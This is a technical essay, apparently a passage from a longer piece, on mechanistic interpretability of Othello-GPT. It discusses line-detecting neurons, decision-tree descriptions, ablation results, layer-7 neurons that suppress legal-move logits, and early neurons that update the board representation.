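A neuron can then handle several lines in a single direction. The diagonal from C0 makes C0 legal if the first square after D1 that isn't theirs is mine, but not if that square is empty. A neuron can follow this rule if its weights halve with each step outwards. For example, E2 could add 8 when it is mine and subtract 8 when it is empty, with 4 for F3, 2 for G4 and 1 for H5, while theirs always counts as 0. The first square that isn't theirs then outweighs all the later ones combined. Large negative contributions can switch the neuron off whenever C0 is filled or D1 isn't theirs.

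Lines in different directions are harder. Consider four boards that are identical except on the squares below, with C0, C3 and F3 empty:

| Board | D1 | E2 | C1 | C2 | Line to C0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theirs | mine | mine | theirs | yes, the diagonal |
| 2 | mine | theirs | theirs | mine | yes, the row |
| 3 | theirs | theirs | theirs | theirs | no |
| 4 | mine | mine | mine | mine | no |

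Across boards 1 and 2, each of the four squares is mine once and theirs once. The same is true across boards 3 and 4, so the two pairs have the same total input for any choice of weights. If the neuron's input is above the threshold on boards 1 and 2, it must also be above the threshold on board 3 or board 4.

The neurons in the 2024 study nevertheless reach an F1 above 0.99. This may be because they mostly combine lines in one board direction, because boards like 3 and 4 are too rare to affect the score, or because earlier layers have already combined several squares into a single direction in activation space that the neuron can use. The F1 scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but counting the board directions each neuron covers would help. If most neurons cover one direction, their board summaries should still show the square next to the target at full strength, and the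 ten-line example exaggerates the advantage of the logit plot.

### Decision trees instead of averages

A decision tree can preserve information about which squares go together. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is C0 empty?", then "Is D1 theirs?", then "Is E2 mine?", and ends in a predicted activation. Singh and colleagues fitted their trees on 6,000 games. The trees could use 320 facts about each position, five per square: three for the square's state, one for whether the last move filled it and one for whether that move flipped its disc.

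Their measure of success was R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the neuron's average activation)

A tree that always predicted the average would have an R² of 0, and a perfect tree would have an R² of 1. The 913 neurons in layer 5 with R² above 0.7 make up 45% of that layer.

Each path in these trees has at most four conditions. A line with one captured disc needs only three, but some combinations of lines need more than four. To recognize both the diagonal and the row to C0, a tree may have to test C0, D1, E2, C1 and C2 in succession. Singh and colleagues list rules with more than four conditions as a limitation of their method. Some of the 1,135 neurons below the cut-off may therefore be good line detectors that respond to too many lines for a small tree to describe.

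The trees can also be used to find the neurons that respond to a given pattern. Singh and colleagues turn each tree into a list of alternatives, one for each path that leads to a high activation. Their tool takes a pattern, such as C0 empty, D1 theirs and E2 mine, and returns every neuron whose list includes a match. A reader can use it to find which neurons detect the line of L5N1393 without inspecting any plots.

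To see how much the trees miss, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the predictions of their trees. They left out layer 7, which small trees describe poorly. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output probabilities changed little. Removing the same neurons or fixing them at their average activations made the model perform much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6. The part of the activation that the trees don't explain seems to have little effect on the model's output.

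A good tree leaves less for the logit plot to add, because anyone who knows the rules of Othello can tell from "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine" that the move is C0. But the tree describes only when the neuron activates, so, like a board summary, it cannot show whether the neuron raises or lowers C0's logit.

Singh and colleagues also found neurons that fire under nearly the same condition but have different outputs. They took the four neurons whose trees best matched the condition that the last move had flipped the disc on G2, and compared their output weights with the probe directions. Two of the neurons add the "G2 is theirs" direction to the residual stream, which is correct after such a move. The other two have different functions related to G2.

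### Removing the neurons for one line

Ablation can show the direction of the effect, at least for a group of neurons. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square lines that make the square legal, one on a diagonal and one in a row or column. They randomly picked one as the target and used the other as a control. The two lines were equally far from the centre, so that a difference in position would not distort the comparison.

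They then used the trees to find all the neurons that respond to the target line and set their activations to zero. They did this in positions from 500 games where the target line was present without the control line, and in positions where the control line was present without the target line. If the neurons detect a specific line, zeroing them should do more damage in the first set.

| Effect on the legal square | All 60 squares, target line | All 60 squares, control line | Outside the middle 4 × 4, target line | Outside the middle 4 × 4, control line |
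|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Average drop in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The logit dropped by 1.612 for the target line and by 0.723 for the control line. If the other logits stay the same, the first drop cuts a move's odds to about a fifth and the second cuts them to about a half. The ratio of the two drops rises from 2.2 to 2.7 for the 48 squares outside the middle 4 × 4. Singh and colleagues suspect that the 12 playable squares next to the centre share more of their neurons.

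Singh and colleagues describe the contrast in their abstract as roughly five- to tenfold. That fits the most severe losses outside the middle 4 × 4, where the probability fell below 1% of its original value about ten times as often for the target line, but it overstates the difference in average logit or probability.

Neurons that respond to several lines probably explain the drop for the control line. A neuron that detects both the diagonal and the row to C0 matches a search for the diagonal, so Singh and colleagues would remove it, and C0 would then lose support on boards where only the row is present. If this explanation is right, the drop for the control line should shrink when the experiment is repeated without removing the neurons whose trees include both lines.

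Even for the target line, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in more than 70% of cases. The model's accuracy hardly changed, because a move counts as lost only if an illegal move becomes more probable than it. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting these moves that their method misses. Possible explanations are neurons with poor trees and the redundancy that dropout encourages.

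The experiment shows that the neurons for a line together raise the logit of the move that the line makes legal, but not that each neuron does. A group of ten could include two that lower the logit, and removing all ten would still lower the average. To find the exceptions, one could ablate the neurons one at a time or look at ten logit plots. The plots are faster but show only direct effects.

### Dictionary features for legal moves

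If several neurons each detect some of the lines to a square, there may be a better unit of analysis than the neuron. One way to look for it is sparse dictionary learning, which trains a second, simpler network to rebuild each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a feature and ideally has a single meaning, even if many neurons contribute to it. A feature has an activation and an output direction, as a neuron does, so we can make a board summary and a logit plot for it too.

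He and colleagues applied the method to a six-layer model with a 128-dimensional residual stream, which they trained themselves without dropout to reduce redundancy. They found many features in the last MLP's output that indicate that a particular square is legal, including one they label "b-3 is legal". They report that, when active, these features contribute directly to the corresponding move's logit.

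This is the clearest case of input and output matching at the level of a whole move, but He and colleagues don't report how many such features there are or how large their effects are. The averaging problem is also most severe for a "legal" feature, because it should fire for every line to its square. A summary of which squares are mine and theirs would therefore show very little, so the map of legal moves is the natural way to recognize the feature from the boards that activate it.

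*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a thesis that reports a later and larger search, describes no feature that fires when one particular move is legal and raises that move's logit. Zhang studied a six-layer model for the 6 × 6 board. For each layer, Zhang trained dictionaries of 8,192 features, some to imitate the MLP and some to reconstruct the residual stream, and fitted decision trees to the features.

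The closest examples are features that are active until someone plays on a certain square. One in layer 0 is active as long as D1 is unplayed. When Zhang set it to zero at one point in a game, the probability of D1 fell from 40.5% to 21.4%. Removing a similar feature for C4, in the residual stream after layer 2, cut the probability of C4 by more than 90% at all 14 points in the game where that move was legal. These features promote a move, but they track whether the square is empty, which is only one of the conditions for a legal move. Both results come from the same game. They measure total effects, so they do not show what the features' logit plots would look like.

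Zhang's method may have made features for legal moves hard to recognize. The trees worked well in the first layer, where 58.1% of the features that imitate the MLP had an F1 above 0.99. In the last layer, where features for legal moves would be most useful, only 1.8% did. The trees could use about 700 facts about each position, but the facts that Zhang lists describe the number and distribution of legal moves, not whether each square is legal. A tree would have to work out "A0 is legal" from individual squares, and even on the small board a corner has 12 possible lines. Zhang allowed at most ten questions per path, which is too few to check them all.

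Zhang likewise concludes that the main obstacle is missing descriptions rather than weak trees. An obvious next step would be to add a fact for each square stating whether a move there is legal. The logit plot is a check that needs no new descriptions. Any last-layer feature that strongly promotes a single move would stand out in it, even if no tree can describe when the feature fires.

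## Last-layer neurons that detect a legal move and lower its logit

Most neurons that respond to flanking lines raise the logit of the move that the lines make legal, but those in layer 7, the last layer, lower it. A layer-7 neuron for C0 fires when C0 is legal, and its output weights lower C0's logit. Lin and colleagues reported this in 2024, and it is the clearest case in Othello-GPT of a logit plot showing the opposite of what one would guess from the boards.

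The boards that activate these layer-7 neurons don't show whether the neurons raise or lower the move's logit. Lin and colleagues picked them with the same test as the others, so a map of legal moves for the C0 neuron would show C0 at nearly 100%, as it would for a layer-5 neuron. Anyone who saw only that map would probably conclude that the neuron raises C0's logit.

For almost all of these layer-7 neurons, the attribution to the neuron's own move is below −0.8. Lin and colleagues don't define the scale. If it is a cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, the output weights point almost directly away from the move's column of the unembedding, and the neuron does little besides lowering that one logit. If it is a plain dot product, like the values in a logit plot, the neuron still lowers the logit, but the size of the effect also depends on the activation and the LayerNorm scale.

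The C0 neuron fires when C0 is legal and lowers its logit, but seeing this takes both the logit plot and the boards that activate the neuron. The logit plot alone would also be misleading, because a single, strongly negative square at C0 suggests a neuron that fires when C0 is illegal, perhaps because there is already a disc on it, and keeps the model from predicting that move. The boards rule this out, since the neuron is almost never on unless one of its lines is present.

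### Removing the neurons, layer by layer

Lin and colleagues checked the effect by ablation. For each neuron, they collected games that contained at least one of its lines, removed the neuron, and recorded how the probability of its move changed. They found few line-detecting neurons in layers 0 to 2. In layers 3 to 6, removing a neuron lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03%. In layer 7, removal raised the probability of the neuron's move by 15%.

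The figures for layers 3 to 6 appear to be percentage points, since probabilities add up to 100% and a loss of 1.5 points shared among the 59 other squares gives each about 0.025. If the layer-7 figure uses the same unit, removing a neuron takes an ordinary legal move from about 13% to 28%, which is a rise of almost 1 in its logit if the other logits stay the same. The corresponding drop for layers 3 to 6 is about 0.14, so the average layer-7 neuron has roughly seven times the effect.

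Part of this difference may come from the neurons' positions in the model. When a layer-5 neuron is missing, later layers can partly compensate, but no layer comes after layer 7. The −1.5 points may therefore understate what the earlier neurons contribute.

The ablation also adds little evidence about the sign of the layer-7 effect. A layer-7 neuron has almost no indirect effect, so if its activation is positive and its output weights lower the C0 logit, removing it has to raise that logit. The ablation does show how large the effect is on real positions.

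The average of 15 percentage points depends on how many legal moves the test positions had. Suppose removing a neuron raises a move's logit by 1. If the move started at 50%, because there was only one other legal move, it gains 23 points, but if it started at 5%, it gains only 7.5. Averaging over layers 3 to 6 could also hide some neurons that lower their move's logit. Lin and colleagues conclude only that the neurons in layers 3 to 5 mostly promote legal moves, which leaves open whether those in layer 6 do.

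The test is also limited because Lin and colleagues tested each neuron on games that contain its lines, so the results give little evidence of its effect when its move is illegal. Each neuron had its own set of games, which suggests that they removed neurons one at a time. This matters for the explanations below.

### Two neurons that nearly cancelled

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* showed signs of this behaviour a year earlier. Nanda calculated how much each neuron's direct effect on C0's logit differed between the H0 run, where C0 was legal, and the G0 run, where it was not. Most neurons made no difference, and about ten made a large one. Two of these were in layer 7, with differences of +2.43 and −2.47.

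Together they come to −0.04, which helps explain why layer 7's MLP looked unimportant when Nanda examined whole layers. He found this odd, since the last layer can affect only the output.

The −2.47 neuron fits the later finding, because it lowers C0 more when C0 is legal. The +2.43 neuron is harder to interpret, because a difference between two runs doesn't show what happened in either of them. If each neuron is active in only one run, there are two possibilities for it:

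| Neuron | Effect on C0 after H0 (legal) | Effect on C0 after G0 (illegal) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The −2.47 neuron | −2.47 | 0 | −2.47 |
| The +2.43 neuron, if it promotes a legal C0 | +2.43 | 0 | +2.43 |
| The +2.43 neuron, if it suppresses an illegal C0 | 0 | −2.43 | +2.43 |

Nanda also found that in each run the dominant layer-7 neuron had an extremely negative effect on C0, which supports the last row. If the +2.43 neuron suppresses C0 when it is illegal, the pair accounts for both runs, whereas if it promoted C0, a third neuron would have to cause the negative effect after G0. This is an inference, because Nanda doesn't identify the neurons by number, but anyone could check it by listing the two neurons' effects in each run.

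Nanda then patched L5N1393 from the H0 run into the G0 run, and both strongly negative effects became much weaker. This also makes sense if one neuron suppresses C0 when it is illegal and the other when it is legal. The patched run is a mixture that no real game produces. L5N1393 has its value for a legal C0, which may be enough to turn down the first neuron, but most other neurons still have their values for an illegal C0, so the second never turns fully on. C0 would then be suppressed much less than in either real run, which would help explain why the patch restored so much more of C0's logit than L5N1393's direct effect alone.

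### Detecting the lines or the prediction

A layer-7 neuron may be able to detect a legal move from the model's provisional prediction, without detecting flanking lines. Earlier layers have already raised the logits of the legal moves, so the residual stream contains this prediction when it reaches layer 7. A neuron whose input weights point along C0's column of the unembedding would fire whenever the model was about to predict C0. Since the model is almost always right about which moves are legal, such a neuron would have a nearly perfect F1 score for the lines to C0.

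The small decision trees that Singh and colleagues fitted work poorly in layer 7, which they think performs "final output cleaning". This might be because a small tree can't check every line to a square, whereas a single direction in the residual stream can summarize all of those lines.

The model's mistakes would help show whether the neuron responds to the prediction or to the lines. If the layers up to 6 have wrongly given C0 a high logit, the neuron should fire only if it responds to the prediction. Mistakes are rare, but more common late in the game. Comparing the neuron's input and output weights would be a quicker check. Nanda suggested searching for neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, because such a neuron erases whatever it detects.

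### Keeping legal moves equally likely

Lin and colleagues suggest that the suppression comes from the training data. The model fits those data best when it gives all legal moves equal probabilities, so their logits have to be equal as well as high.

Earlier layers may have trouble giving all legal moves equal logits. Different neurons detect different lines, so they could raise the logit of a move that is legal along three lines more than that of a move that is legal along one. Layer 7 is the last layer that can correct this imbalance.

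In this invented example, three moves are legal, and layer 7 lowers any logit above 9 to 9. The illegal moves have logits near 0, so their probabilities are negligible.

| Move | Lines | Logit before layer 7 | Probability without layer 7 | Change in layer 7 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 1 | 9 | 3.5% | 0 | 33.3% |
| D5 | 2 | 11 | 25.9% | −2 | 33.3% |
| F3 | 3 | 12 | 70.5% | −3 | 33.3% |

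Training would favor the correction because it lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the move that came next. Averaged over the three moves, the loss is 1.68 without the correction and 1.10 with it. The model would rank all three moves above every illegal one with or without the correction, so a test that counts only illegal predictions would not show the improvement.

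The suppression can even out the legal moves' probabilities only if it lowers some of their logits more than others. If layer 7 subtracted 2 from every legal move's logit, the differences between them would stay the same, and only the gap between legal and illegal moves would shrink. The published results don't show whether the suppression is uneven. Lin and colleagues classified each neuron as on or off, and if they removed one neuron at a time, its move would gain probability over the other legal moves whether or not the neurons normally even out those probabilities.

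Removing all the layer-7 suppressors together would be more informative. If they equalize the legal moves, removing them should spread out the logits of those moves. If they subtract about the same amount from each move, the spread should stay much the same while the gap to the illegal moves widens. Plotting a neuron's activation against its move's logit before layer 7, using only positions where the move is legal, would also help. An equalizing neuron should activate more strongly when the logit is higher.

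### Compensating for dropout

Nanda guessed instead that this part of layer 7 exists to deal with dropout. Othello-GPT's training used two kinds. One randomly sets some of a head's attention weights on earlier moves to zero, and the other does the same to entries in the vectors that layers add to the residual stream. The support that reaches C0's logit therefore varied between training steps, even on the same board.

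A late neuron could reduce this variation. If earlier layers raise C0's logit by 10 to 14, depending on what dropout has removed, a layer-7 neuron that cancelled everything above 9 would leave the logit at 9 every time. The cut-off is essential because cancelling a fixed share, say 70%, would leave between 3 and 4.2, which is just as variable relative to its size.

This is the same mechanism as in the table, so the two explanations are compatible. A neuron that reduces excess support would correct for both extra lines and the randomness of dropout. It is unclear which of the two was enough to make training produce such neurons.

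Nanda's patching result doesn't settle it. Nanda noted that layer 7's behaviour resembles that of certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that lower the logit of the correct name in a sentence-completion task. When researchers remove the heads that raise the name's logit, these heads lower it less, which partly offsets the loss. Layer 7 looks similar when the patched run is compared with the H0 run, because the patched run lacks most of the support for C0 and layer 7 suppresses C0 less. But Nanda patched the G0 run. The patch added support for C0 to that run, and the weaker suppression amplified the change instead of offsetting it.

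A better test would be to start from the H0 run, remove several of the neurons that promote C0, and record how the layer-7 suppressor changes. But removing them should weaken any neuron that responds to the model's provisional prediction, regardless of why it developed, so even a clear result would not show that the suppressor developed because of dropout.

Two other experiments could distinguish between the explanations. One is to switch dropout back on in the trained model and run the same position many times, with and without the layer-7 suppressors. If the suppressors compensate for dropout, C0's logit should vary more without them. The other is to look for the same neurons in the version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained to play good moves. Legal moves aren't equally likely in that version's training games, so there is less reason to equalize their logits. If dropout is the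 main cause and that version was also trained with it, the suppressors should still be there.

### Models without dropout

The most direct test is to retrain Othello-GPT without dropout and see whether the suppressors still appear. Nanda recommended retraining in 2023, and He et al. did something similar in 2024. Their model has 1.2 million parameters, about a twentieth of the original's, and 99.5% of its predictions are legal, compared with 99.9% for the original.

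In their model's last MLP, the features for legal moves apparently raise the logits of those moves, and the researchers don't mention any that lower them. This is consistent with the dropout explanation, but there are two other possible reasons for it. Their model has only six layers, so it may need its last layer to promote legal moves, as layers 5 and 6 do in the original. Their features are also directions in the output of the whole MLP, which is a sum over all its neurons, so a feature that raises C0 could be what remains after some neurons have raised C0 a lot and others have lowered it a little. Ruling out suppressor neurons in this model would require looking at the neurons themselves.

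Leaving out dropout didn't remove the redundancy either. When He and colleagues traced what activated one feature in the third layer, the three largest contributors accounted for only a small part of its activation, and most of the others had the same or nearly the same meaning. If several components do the same job even without dropout, their combined effect can overshoot, and a late correction would still be useful.

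Language models provide stronger evidence that dropout isn't necessary for this type of suppression. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport an athlete plays. Late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the model's top answer. When the researchers replaced the output of an attention layer that promoted the answer, these MLPs lowered its logit less. If the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, this change and a stronger response from other attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

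Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in single neurons. They replaced the output of one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, just before its last MLP layer. In each of the cases where that layer compensated most for the change, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. This neuron typically had a negative effect on the correct next word, which became less negative when the head's output was replaced. Different neurons did this in different contexts, and none was among the top ten in more than 16% of cases.

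These results show that dropout is not generally required for suppressors to form, though it may well have increased their number or strength in Othello-GPT. The need to give legal moves equal probabilities is the better starting explanation, since it follows directly from the training data and would apply with or without dropout. It still needs to be tested by removing the suppressors and checking whether the probabilities of legal moves become less equal.

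### Suppression neurons in language models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that closely resemble those in layer 7. Gurnee and colleagues computed the equivalent of a logit plot for each neuron and looked for neurons that strongly affect a small set of related tokens (words or parts of words). Neurons that raise the logits of such a set become more common from about the middle of the model onwards, with a sudden shift at the very end towards neurons that lower them. The pattern was nearly the same in five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different random starting points, and broadly the same in five Pythia models.

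Neurons that lower the logits of years, such as "1970", fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain and that, together with the neurons that promote the same tokens, they produce a better-calibrated probability. In a calibrated model, events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Giving legal Othello moves equal probabilities is a special case of calibration.

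Lad and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, likewise found the highest density of suppression neurons in the final layers of every model they examined. In some, including Pythia models, predictions sometimes become less certain in those layers, as one would expect if the neurons tone down overconfident predictions. Lad and colleagues also suggest that the neurons may suppress invalid tokens or delete information the model no longer needs. Density alone isn't enough to determine which of these functions the neurons serve.

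Deleting old information is a separate function that can occur much earlier in a model. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita et al., 2023) reports neurons that detect a particular token or short phrase and then remove information about the current token from the residual stream, while also promoting candidates for the next one. These neurons suppress what they detect, as the layer-7 neurons do, but they remove information about a token the model has just processed instead of lowering the logit of a move that may come next.

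Later work has found similar patterns in newer models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 language models. In the later layers of all 12, the balance shifts towards neurons that reduce the direction they detect. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) covers models that run one block of layers several times, then a final set of layers once. In most of these models, the neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens tend to be in the final set, but Ouro also has some in the repeated block.

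## Early neurons that update the board and not the move

Neurons in the last few layers mostly change the logits of particular moves. Many neurons in the first few layers instead change the information about the board in the residual stream, which later layers use to compute which moves are legal. The output weights of these early neurons matter just as much, but the probe plot is the right way to draw them, rather than the logit plot, because it shows which squares the neurons update.

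The best-documented examples come from Lin and colleagues' 2024 project and its two working notes, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* and *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. Both notes use the same 50 games.

### A neuron for every square

The simplest early neurons are in layer 0. L0N1442 fires right after a move to B3 and at no other time in the 50 games. Its output weights point away from the probe's direction for "B3 is empty", so it marks B3 as occupied. L0N1198 does the same for B5.

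Lin and colleagues found L0N1442 by splitting a probe's reading for "B3 is empty" into its terms. Like a logit, the reading is a sum with one term for each head and each neuron. In their first game, B3 is the 30th move. At that move, L0N1442 stood out among the 2,048 neurons in layer 0 with a large negative term.

Lin and colleagues then repeated the search for every move of that game. They counted a neuron as a move detector if its term was more than 100 times the layer's average in size and it made no large contribution in the same direction at any other move. Exactly one neuron met both conditions for each square, and the same neurons fired for the same squares in the 20 games they checked by hand. There seem to be 60 move detectors, one for each square where a player can move.

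It is unclear what the model gains from these neurons. At the start of layer 0, the vector for the last move already identifies the square, and almost nothing else makes L0N1442 fire. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model stores the information twice because it has spare capacity.

Alternatively, the detectors may fill a gap left by the attention heads. In the two examples Lin and colleagues plotted, the layer-0 heads recorded which squares earlier moves had filled, but not the square of the last move. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe placed after those heads and before the layer-0 neurons could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. On a 64-square board, that is about 0.7 errors per position, and the last move's square could account for most of them. Measuring the probe's accuracy on that square before and after the layer-0 neurons would test this.

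### Tracing L1N421

L1N421 updates the board after one kind of capture. Suppose Black plays A4 and captures white discs on B4 and C4, with a black disc on D4 closing the line. White moves next, so all four discs are now "theirs". L1N421 fires when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and its output weights push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

Lin and colleagues found it by looking for a square whose state the model works out between one layer and the next. At the sixth move of their first game, the probe gave C4 about equal probabilities of being "mine" and "theirs" after layer 0, and correctly labelled it "theirs" after layer 1. They traced this shift backwards.

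The reading for "C4 is mine" after layer 1 is the sum of three terms: −0.07 from the stream entering the layer, +0.19 from the layer's attention heads and −0.77 from its MLP. Only the ratios between these numbers are meaningful. The MLP was therefore responsible for the shift away from "mine", and a handful of its neurons had large negative terms. L1N421 supplied about 37% of the shift. The next two, L1N1845 and L1N865, supplied another 30% of the MLP's contribution, and they too push several squares in the column below A4 towards "theirs".

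The input w_in · x can be split in the same way to find out what made L1N421 fire. The table compares this example with a position from game 11 where the last move was also A4 but B4 was still empty.

| Contribution to L1N421's input | First game, neuron fires | Game 11, neuron silent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Layer-0 attention | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Layer-0 neurons | 1.12 | −0.58 |
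| Layer-1 attention | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Total, before the constant b | 3.54 | 0.48 |

In the first game, nearly all of the layer-0 neurons' contribution came from L0N260, the move detector for A4. The starting vector also contributes when the last move is A4. Together these two contributions make up about 60% of the total, and 60% of L1N421's 37% is about 22%. Lin and colleagues therefore estimate that the rule "after A4, update the column below it to theirs" explains 20–25% of the shift at C4. The rest comes from other neurons and from the layer-0 attention heads, whose contribution they did not try to interpret.

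### Fifty games and seven misfires

A move to A4 can capture discs along row A or either diagonal instead of along the column, and then B4 and C4 may be empty or "mine". To see what L1N421 does in such cases, Lin and colleagues picked the 13 games in which at least one of the two squares was not "theirs" after A4.

| B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| Both theirs | 37 | fires, correctly |
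| Both occupied, at least one mine | 7 | fires, wrongly |
| At least one empty | 6 | stays silent |

The neuron therefore detects whether B4 and C4 are occupied, but not whose discs are on them. It doesn't need to detect whether D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. When the neuron fires, it correctly indicates whether B4 and C4 are each occupied in 37 of 44 games, or 84%.

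Later layers corrected all seven mistakes. The probe's probability that the wrongly updated square was "mine" rose above 80% after layer 3 in four games and after layer 4 in two. In the remaining game, C4 was already correct after layer 1, although L1N421 had pushed the probe's reading the other way.

L1N421 may not cause all of the delay. In two of the seven games, the probe misclassified one of the squares after layer 0, before L1N421 acts. Lin and colleagues also used a probe trained on the stream after layer 6, so it may misread the stream after layers 0 and 1. Running the seven games again without L1N421 would show how much sooner the squares settle.

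### How L0N377 keeps L1N421 silent

In game 11, L0N260 fired after the move to A4, as usual, and pushed L1N421 towards firing, but another layer-0 neuron, L0N377, pushed it more strongly away from firing.

L0N377 fires after A4 is played, unless B4 was played earlier in the game. If B4 came first, three attention heads in layer 0 carry a strong negative signal from that move and switch L0N377 off, so L1N421 can fire. L0N377 fired in exactly the five games in which A4 came before B4. These are five of the six games in which L1N421 did not fire. In the sixth, C4 was the empty square. Lin and colleagues presume that a similar mechanism checks C4, but they did not look for it.

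Even in game 11, L0N377 is probably only part of the explanation. Between the two columns of the table, the contribution of the layer-0 neurons falls by 1.70 and that of layer-0 attention by 1.30. The heads may also signal directly to L1N421 that B4 is empty, although the two positions differ in other ways that could matter.

As far as Lin and colleagues traced it, L0N377 affects the board only by controlling another neuron, L1N421. The dot product of L0N377's output weights with L1N421's input weights shows this connection, but a logit plot or a probe plot would not.

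### Why the boards are not enough

We can work out part of a board summary for L1N421 from the counts above. B4 was mine in two of the 44 positions where the neuron fired, and C4 in seven. With mine as 1 and theirs as −1, the averages are −1 for A4, −0.91 for B4 and −0.68 for C4.

L1N421 also fires when B4 and C4 are mine, although the averages make it look as if it detects a column of the opponent's discs. The averages are strongly negative because, after a move at A4, the discs below it are usually theirs, whatever the neuron responds to.

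A map of the last move would show A4 at 100%, which identifies the trigger but not the neuron's effect. A neuron that fires after A4 could lower A4's logit, since nobody can play there again, or record a new disc on A4, as L0N260 does. The probe plot of the output weights shows that L1N421 updates B4, C4 and D4 instead.

The usual probe plot of input weights also wouldn't show the trigger, because its three directions per square (mine, theirs and empty) don't include one for "the last move was here". Singh and colleagues compare input weights with five directions per square, adding one for the square of the last move and one for discs that the last move flipped.

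There is good evidence that later layers can use an update to several squares at once. When Lee and colleagues added the probe directions for several edited squares together, the model's predicted moves matched the edited board with almost no errors. They edited every layer and chose the best strength for each position, so a single neuron's effect would be much weaker. But the result supports reading L1N421's output as three separate updates that happen to share one neuron.

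### What a logit plot would show

Neither working note shows or describes a logit plot for these neurons. Both link to OthelloScope, which has a logit view, but Lin and colleagues used it only to see when neurons fire. The claims below are therefore inferred from the direct-effect formula.

Suppose that L1N421's output weights are roughly the sum of three probe directions, p_B4, p_C4 and p_D4, each pointing towards theirs. For some positive number k, the value in the logit plot at square s is then

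w_out · u_s = k (p_B4 · u_s + p_C4 · u_s + p_D4 · u_s)

If the probe directions are perpendicular to the unembedding columns, the plot is blank and L1N421 appears to have no function. Otherwise, the plot shows the overlap between them. Wong found such overlap in the 6 × 6 model, where the unembedding column for a move points partly along the "theirs" direction for a neighbouring square. With the same kind of overlap in Othello-GPT, L1N421 would faintly raise the logits of squares beside column 4 of the board, and a reader might conclude that it promotes those moves. L0N1442 would lower B3's logit if the "empty" direction for B3 overlaps with B3's unembedding column.

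A more basic problem is that the direct effect has the same pattern on every board, while the consequences of a captured disc depend on its neighbours. Take two boards on which C4 has just become theirs:

| Board | C3 | C4 | C5 | Move that the disc on C4 makes legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mine | theirs | empty | C5 |
| 2 | empty | theirs | mine | C3 |

L1N421 cannot directly raise the logit of C5 on the first board and of C3 on the second, because its output is always a multiple of the same vector. Later neurons can, because they combine the state of C4 with the states of C3 and C5. The move whose logit L1N421 indirectly raises therefore varies from board to board, and no single logit plot could show it.

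Zhang measured such an effect in a 6 × 6 model, using dictionary features instead of neurons. In layer 0, one feature marks a last move to F2 and another marks a last move to D0. In one position where the last move was F2, Zhang swapped the two features' activations, so that the model received the signal for D0. The combined probability of D5 and F1, which are legal only after F2, fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. The probability of C5, which is legal only after D0, rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. The moves that F2 makes legal depend on the other discs, so a plot of the feature's output weights could not have predicted these changes.

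Removing an early neuron may still have little effect. In another position, Zhang zeroed features that record an opponent's disc on B2 and measured the probability of B0, a move that would be legal only without that disc. Doing this in layer 4 raised the probability from 0.02% to 7.4%, but in layers 2 and 3 it stayed below 0.1%, possibly because later layers recovered the information. If later layers can also recover what L1N421 contributes, ablating it would hardly affect the predicted moves, even though it helps track the board.

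The model can also pick legal moves without the direct effects of its early neurons. Maar replaced the residual stream just before layer 7's neurons with the sum of the stream after layer 0 and the output of layer 7's attention heads. This removes everything that layers 1 to 6 add directly to the final stream. The share of illegal top choices rose only from 0.007% to 0.061% over 1,024 games. But the edit also removes the direct effects of layers 5 and 6, where many neurons do promote moves. The result therefore shows that the model has another route to the answer through layer 7's attention heads. It doesn't show that the direct effects normally go unused.

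### Neurons that flip discs

Tracking flips is harder than recording new discs, because a disc can change owner many times in a game. Othello-GPT's board record includes these flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the linear probe with a baseline that represents the board as if no disc ever flipped, and the probe achieves 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

Nanda and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream for whether the last move flipped a given disc. A probe for it had an F1 score of 75% at layer 0 and 95% by layer 3. Subtracting the direction for a disc that had just flipped moved the model's predictions towards the board without that flip. Measured against that board, the predictions had 0.49 errors per position, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction.

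L1N1411, a neuron that Maar described in 2025, writes to this direction. In one of Maar's games, the layer 1 attention heads marked D3 as mine, possibly because they had copied its owner from a few moves earlier. L1N1411 then correctly marked D3 as flipped and theirs. Its input weights suggest that it responds to a new disc on F5, G6 or H7 that captures every disc, including D3, on the diagonal between it and C2, where the opponent already has a disc.

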